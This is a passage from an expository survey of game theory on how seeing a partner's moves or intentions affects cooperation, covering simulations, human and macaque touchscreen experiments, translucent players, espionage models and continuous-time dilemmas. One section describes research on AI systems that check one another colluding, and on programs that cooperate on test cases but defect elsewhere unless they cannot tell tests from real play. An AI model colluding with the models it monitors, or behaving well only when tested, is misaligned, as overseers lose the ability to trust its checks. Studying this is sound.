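2. The program calculated the long-run average payoff for every pairing of strategies.
3. In each generation, strategies that earned more than the population average gained in share and the others shrank. A strategy that fell below 0.1 per cent of the population died out.
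4. About once every 100 generations, a new random strategy entered with a share of 0.11 per cent.

The researchers ran this 80 times for each of six values of p_see, with a billion generations in each run.

### Why cooperation collapses in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The table shows the percentage of the population using each strategy, averaged over all generations. Generous tit-for-tat players copy the partner's last move but sometimes forgive a defection. "Short-lived" covers rare strategies that appeared and then died out.

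| p_see | Win-stay, lose-shift | More forgiving version of it | Generous tit-for-tat | Leader-follower | Short-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 79.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 80.3 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| 0.3 | 56.3 | 22.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| 0.4 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 59.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 17.8 | 66.7 |

Win-stay, lose-shift dominates up to a p_see of 0.3 and then collapses, even though visibility protects its players against unconditional defectors. When p_see is 0, these players keep returning to cooperation, so a defector earns about 3.0 a round against them, and defectors take over any mixture of the two types. When p_see is 0.4, players who see a defection can refuse to cooperate, so the defector earns only 2.5, and win-stay, lose-shift beats defectors if it starts with half the population.

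But visibility also lets a player cheat a cooperator at no risk. A "treacherous" variant defects whenever it sees the partner's move and otherwise plays like win-stay, lose-shift. A treacherous player who sees cooperation gets 5, then 1 in the next round when both defect, for an average of 3, the same as steady cooperation. The victim gets 0 and then 1. Because treacherous players lose nothing by cheating and leave honest players worse off, they can replace the honest ones. But they do badly against other strategies, and leader-followers soon displaced them in the simulations.

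A leader-follower defects when she has seen nothing and cooperates when she sees her partner defect. If two of them meet when p_see is 0.5, whoever acts first gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each leads half the time, so both average 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation but more than the average of about 2 that the population earned at this level of visibility. To limit exploitation by unconditional defectors, leader-followers become much less willing to follow after both players defect in a round.

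The arrangement needs one player to see the other's move in almost every round. At a p_see of 0.4, neither player sees the other's move in a fifth of rounds. Both then defect, and each afterwards treats the other as a likely defector. Even at a p_see of 0.5, a follower has to trust that her turn to lead will come. Over six rounds, about 11 per cent of these players will follow at least five times and earn less than they would if both players always defected.

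The size of the collapse depends on R. When R is 3, cheating a win-stay, lose-shift player and then going through one round of mutual defection earns exactly as much as continuing to cooperate. Unakafov and colleagues varied R while keeping the other payoffs fixed, and found that cooperative strategies prevailed at every level of visibility when R was above about 3.2. Visibility still reduced cooperation, but by much less. For R of 3.6 or more, non-cooperative strategies made up less than 5 per cent of the population at a p_see of 0.3 and somewhat more than 5 per cent at 0.5. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly robust, but the large fall was found with payoffs that already made cooperation precarious.

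The researchers also suggest that the cause may be unequal information rather than information itself. In any round of a transparent game, at most one player can see the other's move, so raising p_see also raises the share of rounds in which one player has an advantage over the other.

People don't necessarily follow the simulated pattern. In Ghidoni and Suetens's experiments, playing in sequence *raised* cooperation when incentives were intermediate. The simulation selects strategies that withstand a billion generations of random challengers, a much harsher test than two people reaching an understanding in a laboratory. Its players also remember only one round, and according to the paper, longer memories could change the results considerably.

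### Why visibility helps in the concert game

Nobody in the concert game wants to exploit a partner's cooperation in the way a defector does. The difficulty is deciding who gives way, and seeing the other's move settles that. These are the percentages from the same kind of simulation:

| p_see | Challengers | Turn-takers | Challenger and leader-follower hybrid | Leader-followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
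| 0 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 57.1 | 41.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 34.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 37.5 | 31.8 | 26.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 74.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Two challengers both insist until one gives way by mistake. That player then keeps giving way until the next mistake starts a new contest. Turn-takers alternate between insisting and giving way. Leader-followers insist unless they see the other player insist. This rule becomes the only one-shot equilibrium when the chance of seeing the other's move reaches 1/3.

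A follower here makes no sacrifice, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because she gets 3 by giving way and only 2 if she also insists. At a p_see of 0.5, the pair coordinates in nearly every round and each player averages 3.5, the highest average possible. At 0.4, leader-followers average only 3.2 because they still clash in the fifth of rounds when neither sees the other. Cooperation therefore dips slightly at 0.4, as leader-followers displace turn-takers, who can coordinate from memory.

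For all these results, Unakafov and colleagues assumed that the players are equally fast on average, because speed is itself a strategic choice. In the concert game, a player wants to act first and insist on their own preference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is usually better to wait, because defectors want to exploit a cooperator and cooperators want to avoid a defector. If speed could evolve, players would come to act as early or as late as the game allowed.

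Unequal speeds can change the outcome in both games. Suppose that in the concert game the slower player sees the faster one's move in 60 per cent of rounds, and the faster player sees the slower one's in 10 per cent. In the only equilibrium, the faster player insists and the slower player gives way, even when she has not seen the other's move. The players then always coordinate, but the slower one always gets 3 rather than 4.

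Acting slowly can protect cooperators in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper considers players who act more slowly than unconditional defectors, defect if they see the other player's move, and cooperate if they don't. If these players see a defector's move more than five eighths of the time, they can do at least as well as the defectors once they are common enough. The paper describes the assumptions behind this example as artificial.

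### People and monkeys at a transparent screen

Members of the same group tested the concert game on people and rhesus macaques in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* (Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues, 2023). Two players sat face to face on either side of a transparent touchscreen, and each could watch the other's hand as it reached for one of two coloured targets.

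Each player had trained alone and learned that one colour paid 2 units and the other 1. The better colour was different for the two partners. When they played together, choosing the same target earned them each 2 extra units, so the payoffs were the same as in the simulations. People received 1.5 euro cents per unit, and monkeys received about 0.14 millilitres of liquid. The colours swapped sides at random, and players had 1.5 seconds to choose.

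The human participants were 38 adults in 19 pairs, who played 300 or 400 rounds. They knew that their reward depended on both players' choices, but had to work out the payoffs themselves. By the last 200 rounds, ten pairs were taking turns between the two colours, five had settled on one player's favourite, and four had failed to coordinate. Understanding the payoffs seems to have mattered for turn-taking, since 14 of the 20 turn-takers could describe them afterwards, compared with 1 of the other 18 participants.

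Six male macaques played in nine pairs over many sessions. All nine pairs learned to coordinate, but none took turns. Five pairs each settled on one colour, in each case the faster monkey's favourite, as expected from the model with unequal speeds. The other four each settled on one side of the screen, which shared the rewards evenly only because the colours moved at random.

The monkeys could keep up these habits without watching each other in every round, so the researchers trained two of them with a human partner who switched colours about every 20 rounds. At first the monkeys mostly chose their own colour, but they later learned to follow the human. In one late session, a monkey acted about 260 milliseconds after the human in rounds when both chose the human's colour, but at almost the same time when both chose the monkey's.

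To check whether he had learned the pattern of rewards without watching the human's hand, the researchers placed an opaque barrier over the targets for the middle third of a session, hiding the hand but not the face. Both monkeys stopped following and went back to their own colours. The human kept to the same pattern of blocks, so memory of past rewards can't explain why the monkeys had followed before, and they needed to see the hand move.

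When the two trained monkeys played each other again, they began to alternate in some sessions by racing to act first. In their second session together, the monkey whose colour they chose had acted roughly 100 milliseconds earlier on average. Moeller and colleagues used the difference in timing to estimate each monkey's chance of seeing the other's move, assuming a probability of 0.5 when he acted 50 milliseconds later and 0.98 when he acted 150 milliseconds later. This estimate correlated with whether he followed the other monkey's choice, at about 0.65 from trial to trial and above 0.9 when averaged over eight trials. The exact curve is an assumption, but other plausible curves gave similar results.

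This is close to the leader-follower strategy from the simulations, but it appeared in only one pair of monkeys, and only after training with a human. Moeller and colleagues found significant alternation in only two of the pair's six sessions after that training.

In human pairs that took turns, the faster player was about as likely to switch to the partner's colour as to their own. Only one of the ten pairs showed anything like the monkeys' link between speed and choice, and it was much weaker. The turn-takers' actions were about 103 milliseconds apart on average, and on the researchers' curve a gap of that size gives the slower player roughly a 90 per cent chance of seeing the other's choice. The simulations predict leader-follower behaviour at such high visibility, but these people alternated regardless of who was faster.

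Visibility may still have helped the human pairs take turns. Pairs that didn't take turns acted only 61 milliseconds apart on average, so those that did may have been waiting for each other. But only the monkeys faced the opaque barrier, so the experiment can't show how many human pairs would have taken turns without seeing each other's hands.

### A game with more than two choices

The group has since replaced the two targets with a continuous game in which players can change course at any moment. Lewen, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making*, had pairs of people steer cursors on a transparent screen for two 20-minute blocks. The screen always showed three targets. One paid 7 cents to whoever reached it first and stayed on it for a second. Each of the other two required both players and paid 5 cents to one and 2 cents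 to the other.

Of the 58 pairs in the analysis, 14 collected almost only joint targets and 14 almost only single ones. The remaining 30 settled on a stable mixture. Many of these 30 used visible "invitations", in which one player went to a joint target and waited there while the other was collecting a single target. Partners accepted 88 per cent of these invitations, and 79 per cent even when the next single target was closer. *Beyond discrete social decisions* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional game played in rounds would not record such events.

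The more skilful player could often have earned more by racing for single targets than by cooperating. Lewen and colleagues estimate that the most any player lost this way was 8.70 euros, more than 42 per cent of what that player earned. The difference in skill between two players did not predict whether they cooperated. In *Influence of interpersonal personality traits on cooperative and competitive behavior*, Manivasagam, Ruß and colleagues use the same game to study whether personality predicts cooperation.

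## What if a player's intention shows before the move is made?

In the transparent games of the previous section, players saw each other's acts, such as a hand reaching for a target. A plan can also leak before a player acts. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, give the example of two large firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a much larger penalty p. Each firm first discusses the decision privately with its board, and with probability ε the other firm learns its plan.

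Suing adds r whatever the rival does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But suppose each firm believes that a rival who learned of a planned lawsuit would sue too. Suing then gains the firm r for certain but adds a probability ε of losing p, so not suing is better when pε > r. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 20 and a 10 per cent chance of a leak, a firm that decides to sue gains 1 but loses 2 on average.

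Halpern and Pass call such players translucent. An ordinary, "opaque" player compares his options while holding the other player's choice fixed, whereas a translucent player considers what the other would do if he changed his mind, which may differ for each option.

When a player's intention leaks, Halpern and Pass consider only where each player believes the resulting chain of reactions would end. They object to drawing the leak as an extra move in a game tree, because a player who learns of a plan may change her own, this change may leak in turn, and so on without limit. It is also unclear what a player "intends" if he is ready to revise his plan at any moment.

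Such beliefs can justify many strategies. Suppose the players are rational, each believes that the other would stay rational even if he himself switched strategies, each believes that the other believes this, and so on. Halpern and Pass prove that, without further restrictions on beliefs, this excludes a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. The test is then repeated on the strategies that remain. Cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, because cooperating can earn 3 and defecting can earn as little as 1. Defection also survives, so predicting what players will do requires more specific assumptions about their beliefs.

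### When does a belief in being seen justify cooperation?

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) specifies those beliefs for a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays c to give the other player a larger amount, b. Player 1 intends to cooperate but is considering defecting. He believes that player 2 will cooperate with probability β if he keeps to his plan, and that if he decides to defect, she will detect this with probability α and defect too.

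1. If he cooperates, he pays c and receives b with probability β, so he expects βb − c.
2. If he defects, he pays nothing. He receives b only if she would have cooperated and fails to detect his decision, so he expects (1 − α)βb.
3. Cooperating is at least as good when βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to αβb ≥ c.

The product αβ is the probability that a player who defects loses a partner who would otherwise have cooperated. He should cooperate if the expected loss from defecting is at least as large as what he saves by defecting.

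The Prisoner's Dilemma used so far fits this form, with c = 1, b = 3 and an extra point for each player whatever happens. Suppose player 1 expects 60 per cent of people to cooperate and thinks they would detect a decision to defect 60 per cent of the time. Then αβb is 1.08, just above the cost of 1. He expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting. If he lowers his estimate of α, the chance of detection, to 50 per cent, defecting yields 1.9, so he should defect. Even a player who thinks others would always detect a decision to defect should defect if he expects fewer than a third of them to cooperate.

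### What the model explains

Capraro and Halpern apply the same reasoning to three other games. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical damaged luggage. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the person who made it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty of the same size. In this version of the public goods game, players decide simultaneously how much to pay into a shared pool. In Bertrand competition, firms set prices and the firm with the lowest price takes the whole market. Cooperating means claiming the maximum, contributing everything or charging the highest price.

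| Game | What experiments find | How a belief in detection accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation rises with the benefit and falls with the cost | A larger benefit means more to lose if the partner retaliates |
| Traveller's Dilemma | Cooperation falls as the bonus and penalty grow | Undercutting the other claim becomes more profitable |
| Public goods game | Cooperation rises with the return on contributions and with group size | More people may notice and withhold contributions |
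| Bertrand competition | Cooperation falls with the number of firms and with the minimum price | One low price is enough to ruin a cooperator |

Group size has opposite effects in the last two games. In the public goods game, let ρ be the amount each player receives for every dollar in the pool. A player who keeps a dollar gains 1 − ρ, but with probability αβ he loses the ρ he would have received from each of the other N − 1 players' contributions. Contributing is therefore rational when αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ. If α is 0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.5, the group must have at least 12 players.

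In Bertrand competition, a firm that charges the highest price earns something only if every rival does the same. If it expects each of eight rivals to cooperate with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them do is about 17 per cent. When the minimum price is a fifth of the maximum, the firm then does better by charging the minimum, however likely its rivals are to detect that intention.

Some other theories fail to explain these patterns. In a later version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern (2016) consider quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but less often when those mistakes lose them more. It implies that cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma cannot exceed 50 per cent, but experimenters have seen nearly 80 per cent when the benefit was ten times the cost. However, a model by Charness and Rabin, in which people also care about total welfare and about whoever is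 worst off, reproduces every pattern in the table without assuming any leak.

The patterns are therefore weak evidence for translucency, especially since the model predicts only whether cooperation rises or falls, not by how much. Even to predict the direction, Capraro and Halpern have to assume that the population includes people with all combinations of α and β. They leave measuring α to future experiments.

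The model also assumes that a player intends to cooperate by default. To support this, Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Rand and colleagues in which people under time pressure cooperated more, on average, than people who had to wait before deciding. The model further assumes that detecting a defection doesn't reduce a player's payoff, and that anyone who detects one responds by defecting.

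### What if nobody can actually see?

In a typical laboratory dilemma, strangers play through computers, so no facial expression or tone of voice can reveal a player's plan. The correct value of α is then zero, and a selfish player should defect. Capraro and Halpern concede that the belief that others can see one's intentions is "arguably inappropriate" in this setting. They suggest that people form this belief in everyday life, where others often notice and react, and bring it into the laboratory out of habit.

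Some evidence suggests that people make this kind of mistake. Capraro and Halpern cite work by Gilovich and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how well others can read their internal states. Liars, for example, thought their lies were easier to detect than they were. Capraro and Halpern also cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people give more in public goods games and litter less. These studies are weaker evidence, because the pictures may make people worry about their reputation instead of a partner's retaliation.

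A false belief explains a player's behaviour as well as a true one, but it gives her no good reason to cooperate once she recognises it as false. She may not recognise it if she always cooperates. She can learn how often others cooperate, so her estimate of β may become accurate, but she never learns whether they would have noticed if she had decided to defect.

Capraro and Halpern also use the model to explain Shafir and Tversky's finding that people cooperate less when they know the other player's choice. A partner whose choice is already known can't respond to a change of plan, so a translucent player no longer has a reason to cooperate. This would account for the fall in cooperation, but not for the 16 per cent who still cooperated after learning that the other player had cooperated.

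### When a whole strategy leaks

In Matsui (1989), *Information Leakage Forces Cooperation*, two players choose complete strategies for an infinitely repeated game. Before play begins, there is a small probability that one of them actually learns the other's strategy and can revise their own in response.

Matsui proved that if the probability of espionage is positive but small enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium has a Pareto-efficient payoff. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other possible outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a small risk of espionage therefore rules out permanent mutual defection, which is an equilibrium without leaks.

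Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far plan to defect forever, which earns each of them 1 per round.

1. Player 1 switches to a new strategy: defect in the first round, then copy player 2's previous move.
2. If the new strategy doesn't leak, player 2 defects in every round and so does he. He still earns 1 a round, so the switch has cost him nothing.
3. If it does leak, player 2 sees that he will start cooperating if she cooperates first. She would lose 1 point in the first round and gain 2 in every later one, so she revises her plan and cooperates.
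4. Player 1 then earns 4 in the first round and 3 in each round after that.

The switch sometimes helps player 1 and never hurts him, so permanent mutual defection is not an equilibrium. Player 2 can't deter him by threatening to punish the switch, because she never sees him act differently unless she has read his strategy. A player can challenge other inefficient outcomes similarly, by behaving as expected while including an offer in the strategy that only someone who reads it will see.

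A tiny chance of being seen is enough because a player loses nothing if nobody reads the hidden offer. In the one-shot Stag Hunt, by contrast, that chance had to exceed 1/5.

The argument works only if the game is repeated, because in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player 2 who could read player 1's plan would defect whatever player 1 planned. An arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other occasionally defects can also be Pareto efficient, so efficiency does not guarantee equal treatment.

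### Paying to learn the other's plan

In *Games with espionage*, Solan and Yariv (2004) model two players who choose their plans before play starts. Player 1 can buy a noisy signal of how player 2 intends to respond. In Capraro and Halpern's model, players get their information free, and all of them may be translucent.

In games where each player has two actions, Solan and Yariv find that the price of information determines whether player 1 buys it, but not what information he buys. They also find that he acts as if the signal were certain, although he knows it may be wrong.

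A sequential Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs illustrates both. Player 1 moves first, and player 2 has already committed either to copy his move or to defect whatever he does. Suppose player 1 buys a signal that identifies her plan correctly with probability a, cooperates if it reads "copy", and defects otherwise.

- If she plans to copy, she expects 3a + (1 − a).
- If she plans to defect, she expects 4(1 − a) + a.

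The two are equal when a is 0.6. She would always plan to copy if the signal were more accurate than that, and always plan to defect if it were less accurate. Player 1 has a reason to buy the signal only if she might do either, so its accuracy must be 60 per cent whatever the price. Following a signal this inaccurate is still sensible if the probability that she plans to copy is between a quarter and three sevenths.

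Player 2's expected payoff in this equilibrium is 2.2, compared with 1 when nobody can spy. She benefits from being spied on because it lets her show that she may reciprocate. Player 1 gains much less. If Player 2 plans to copy with probability one third, the signal is worth only about 0.13 to him before he pays for it. Mutual defection without spying is still an equilibrium.

In the 1998 version of the paper, Solan and Yariv apply the idea to the chain-store game, in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and the established shop plans either to fight a price war or to tolerate the competition. Under backward induction without spying, the newcomer enters and the shop tolerates it, because a price war would hurt both. When spying is cheap enough, some established shops plan to fight and others don't. In the 2004 version, they add that espionage occurs in such games only if the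 shop's payoff in the equilibrium without spying differs from what it could earn by committing openly in advance.

### Programs that can partly read each other

A computer program is a plan that another program can read. Suppose each player submits a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program receives the other's code before choosing. One simple program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, they cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

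A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will not cooperate if its opponent's code differs even trivially. A program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", instead searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, and two copies of it cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that can read each other only in part. They were interested in AI systems that people use to check one another, where cooperation between the systems may amount to collusion. They used eight programs and the same Prisoner's Dilemma as above with 1 subtracted from every payoff, so mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 0. Each program receives a set of probabilities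 for which of the eight it is facing. Two parameters then determine what it does:

- **Transparency** is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. At 0 a program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows exactly which program it faces.
- **Caution** is the probability a program requires before it cooperates. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if there is at least an 80 per cent chance that the opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

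The researchers calculated the equilibria for 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. The information reflected how similarly programs behaved in one set of runs and how similar their code was in another.

With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 0.5 the threshold is 0.14 for behavioural information and 0.07 for information about code, while at a caution of 1 both kinds of information require complete transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they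 kept cycling.

The shift is abrupt partly because each program switches from defection to cooperation when a probability crosses a fixed value. The abruptness also depends on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs, which leaves the outcome of some pairings open. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer for their main results. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but without a single threshold. The threshold of 0.48 therefore applies only to these eight programs and this measure of transparency.

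Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. If one player submits a program that defects regardless of what it detects, the other can't gain by submitting a more cooperative one. In Matsui's game, a player who reads the other's leaked strategy can choose a new reply, so the other has a reason to hide an offer in that strategy. A program that always defects can't accept such an offer. Even so, when the eight programs were fully transparent to each other, every simulated population reached full cooperation from a random starting mix of programs.

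Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some information makes no difference. Suppose each player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. A player could then swap a cooperative program for a defecting one without provoking a response, and the only equilibrium outcomes in which nobody randomises are those of the blind game. For example, if players see only how a program acts on a set of test cases, its owner can make it cooperate on those and defect elsewhere. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real game.

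## What if both players can react and change course at any moment?

In the early 1990s, US airlines began using a computerised system that let them change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep prices high together, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) use the case to introduce the general question of whether people cooperate more when they can respond to each other almost at once.

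In the games discussed so far, players usually committed to a choice or a plan, and a leak helped only players who had not yet committed. In a continuous-time game, no choice is final until the game ends. Each player sees what the other is currently doing, can switch between cooperation and defection at any time, and earns payoffs continuously at a rate that depends on both players' current choices. Players are limited by the reaction lag τ, the shortest time in which one can respond to a change in the other's behaviour, measured as a fraction of the game's length.

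### No last move to reason back from

If two selfish players know they will play exactly 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma in one minute, backward induction rules out cooperation. Nobody can retaliate after round 60, so both defect in that round. Since they will do so whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 59, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. Dividing the minute into 6,000 rounds doesn't change the result.

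This argument starts from the last move, but in continuous time there is no last move. However close the players are to the end, one could still respond to the other at a later moment. Theorists have drawn three different conclusions about what selfish players will do.

The simplest approach is to treat the reaction lag as the length of a round. If the lag τ is 0.01 of the game's length, the game has 100 rounds, and the players defect in all of them.

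Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, instead view continuous time as a series of rounds that become infinitely short. They limit how often each player can switch, and discard any strategy if an alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. After they repeat this test on the remaining strategies, games like the Prisoner's Dilemma have only one outcome left, in which both players cooperate throughout. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011), in a draft of *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, explain the intuition:

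- Suppose both players are cooperating and each can switch once more. A player who defects gains only for an instant, because the other defects in reply, and both then earn the lower payoff until the end.
- Suppose both are defecting and each can switch at least twice more. A player can try cooperating and go back to defection at once if the other doesn't follow. The attempt costs practically nothing.

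In their 1993 model, Bergin and MacLeod require a player who switches actions to keep the new one for a short time, which they then shrink towards zero. The gain from a defection shrinks with it, so a threat to retaliate can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each player at least the payoff from mutual defection, including both full cooperation and permanent defection.

These predictions are closer than they look. A near-equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own. Simon and Stinchcombe prove that if the rounds are short enough, every equilibrium of the continuous game is close to a near-equilibrium of the game played in rounds. So with 6,000 rounds, players who reason exactly still defect, but cooperating for almost the whole game can be a near-equilibrium. Whether real people defect or cooperate depends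 partly on whether they bother to pursue very small gains.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a minute

Friedman and Oprea tested these predictions on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs played for 60 seconds and then changed partners at random, usually for 32 periods in all. Mutual cooperation paid each player 10 points, and mutual defection paid each y. If only one defected, the defector received x and the cooperator 0. These payoffs are for a whole period, so two players who both cooperated for half of it and both defected for the other half would each earn 5 + y/2. Each point was worth 5 cents.

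The experiment had three main treatments:

- **Continuous:** players could switch at any time and always saw the partner's current choice. The computer registered a switch in less than 50 milliseconds.
- **Eight steps:** the period consisted of eight steps of 7.5 seconds. Only a player's last choice in each step counted, and the partner saw it only when the step ended.
- **One-shot:** only the choice at the end of the 60 seconds counted, and neither player saw the other's choice before then.

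The table shows the median percentage of time in which both players cooperated, once they had played 12 periods for practice.

| Temptation (x) | Punishment (y) | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1 | 75.0 | 0 |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four cases | | 89.3 | 25.0 | 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma used in earlier sections, scaled so that mutual cooperation pays 10, has an x of about 13.3 and a y of about 3.3, which makes it slightly milder than the easiest of these four cases. The payoffs strongly affected cooperation in the eight-step treatment, but in continuous time most pairs cooperated even in the hardest case.

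The computer chose each player's starting action at random, so only about a quarter of pairs began with mutual cooperation. Of the others, 95 per cent eventually reached it, in a median time of 2.9 seconds. Typically one player switched to cooperation and the other followed about a second later.

Cooperation then lasted almost to the end of the period. In nearly half of cases, a player's period included no break from mutual cooperation, and in another 30 per cent it included only one. When cooperation ended early, it usually ended with less than three seconds left. The median player responded to a defection in 0.621 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the period.

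Some players defected in the middle of a period, apparently to see whether their partner was paying attention. When players defected with more than ten seconds left, they returned to cooperation in 82 per cent of cases, and in another 16 per cent their partner offered to resume it by briefly cooperating again. A few players "blitzed", switching to defection and back before their partner could react, but each blitz earned them only a fraction of a cent.

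### Why holding out costs so little

Friedman and Oprea explain these results with an idea that economist Roy Radner applied in 1986 to games with a fixed number of rounds. Suppose each player follows a cutoff strategy. The player cooperates until a chosen time, but if the other player defects first, the player defects as soon as possible and keeps defecting to the end. Let the game last one unit of time, and suppose player 2 plans to defect at time u.

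1. Player 1's best reply is to defect slightly earlier, at u − τ. He then earns x during the reaction lag, and player 2's answer arrives just when she would have defected anyway.
2. Suppose he instead plans to cooperate until the end unless she defects. During the interval before u he earns 10 where he could have had x, which costs him (x − 10)τ.
3. When she defects at u, he needs time τ to respond. In that interval he earns 0 where he could have had y, which costs him another yτ.
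4. Holding out therefore costs him (x + y − 10)τ compared with the best reply, whatever u is.

In the first section's terms, x − 10 is greed and y is fear, so the most a player can lose by holding out is greed plus fear, multiplied by the reaction lag. He can know this loss is small without guessing when his partner will defect.

Defecting much too early can lose him far more. If he defects a length of time z before she would have, and z is longer than the lag τ, he earns (10 − y)(z − τ) less than with the best reply, because both players earn y when they could have been earning 10.

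The case with x = 14 and y = 8 shows how much the lag, τ, matters. Players in the continuous treatment had a lag of about 0.01, while the eight-step treatment imposed a lag of 1/8.

| | τ = 0.01 | τ = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that holding out can cost: 12τ | 0.12 points | 1.5 points |
| Cost of defecting halfway through, if the partner would have held out: 2(0.5 − τ) | 0.98 points | 0.75 points |

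With the short lag, a player who holds out risks 0.12 points, or 0.6 cents, and avoids a possible loss eight times as large. With the long lag, he risks 1.5 points, and full cooperation earns a player only 2 points more than full defection, so holding out is a poor gamble unless he is very confident in his partner.

This also explains why cooperation doesn't unravel. It would unravel if each player kept planning to defect just before the other, moving their cutoffs back to the start of the game. But each step gains a player at most (x + y − 10)τ over holding out, so someone who doesn't care about 0.6 of a cent has no reason to take the first one.

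### How much cooperation should there be?

To derive a number from this argument, Friedman and Oprea assume that players use a range of cutoff times, but only times that do at least as well on average as holding out until the end.

1. Compared with holding out, a player who defects first earns x for the length of the lag, when he would otherwise have earned 0 after his partner's defection. This gains him xτ.
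2. He loses 10 − y for every unit of time that his partner would have gone on cooperating. Defecting first therefore breaks even when that time averages xτ/(10 − y).
3. If cutoffs are spread evenly between the earliest one and the end, the average cutoff is halfway between them. The earliest is then 2xτ/(10 − y) before the end.
4. Cooperation stops as soon as either player reaches their cutoff. The median for the earlier of two such times gives a predicted cooperation rate of

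1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y).

With x = 14 and y = 8, this is about 1 − 9.9τ. If τ is 0.01, the result is 90.1 per cent, so in half of all pairs cooperation should last until about six seconds before the end. If τ is 1/8, the result is negative. The earliest worthwhile cutoff would then come before the game began, so the prediction is no cooperation.

| x | y | Continuous: predicted | Continuous: observed | Eight steps: predicted | Eight steps: observed |
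|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 96.7 | 93.1 | 58.8 | 75.0 |
| 18 | 4 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| 14 | 8 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 8 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula fits well considering that its only adjustable value is the measured reaction time, but this is partly luck, because two errors offset each other. The model assumes that players cooperate from the start, whereas real pairs took a few seconds to start cooperating and then kept cooperating for longer than predicted. When x was 14 and y was 8, the median pair last cooperated after 97.4 per cent of the period, compared with a prediction of 90.1 per cent.

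Friedman and Oprea also acknowledge that they don't fully justify their assumptions. The game has many other near-equilibria, including some with little cooperation, and they chose cutoff strategies partly because their players appeared to use them.

Three more sessions tested the formula more fairly, on new data. They used x = 18 and y = 4 and varied the number of steps in a period from 2 to 60, with every player experiencing every version. The formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 steps, and 47, 72, 86 and 93 per cent cooperation with 8, 15, 30 and 60 steps. Observed cooperation followed these predictions closely. It never developed with 2 or 4 steps, rose almost in a straight line as the steps became shorter, and approached the level of the continuous treatment when each step lasted one second.

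Cooperation therefore requires only a reaction lag that is short compared with the game, not continuous time. But with shorter steps, players both learned their partner's choice sooner and were locked into their own for less time. These sessions can't show how much each change contributed.

### Why the same visibility undermines final choices

In Unakafov and colleagues' simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each round's choice was final, and visibility eventually undermined cooperation. A player who cheated a win-stay, lose-shift partner gained 2 points in that round because the partner could not take his move back, then lost 2 points in the next.

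Now suppose the victim could see the defection and stop cooperating after a hundredth of the round. The cheat would gain 0.02 points before the victim reacted and lose 1.98 over the rest of the round.

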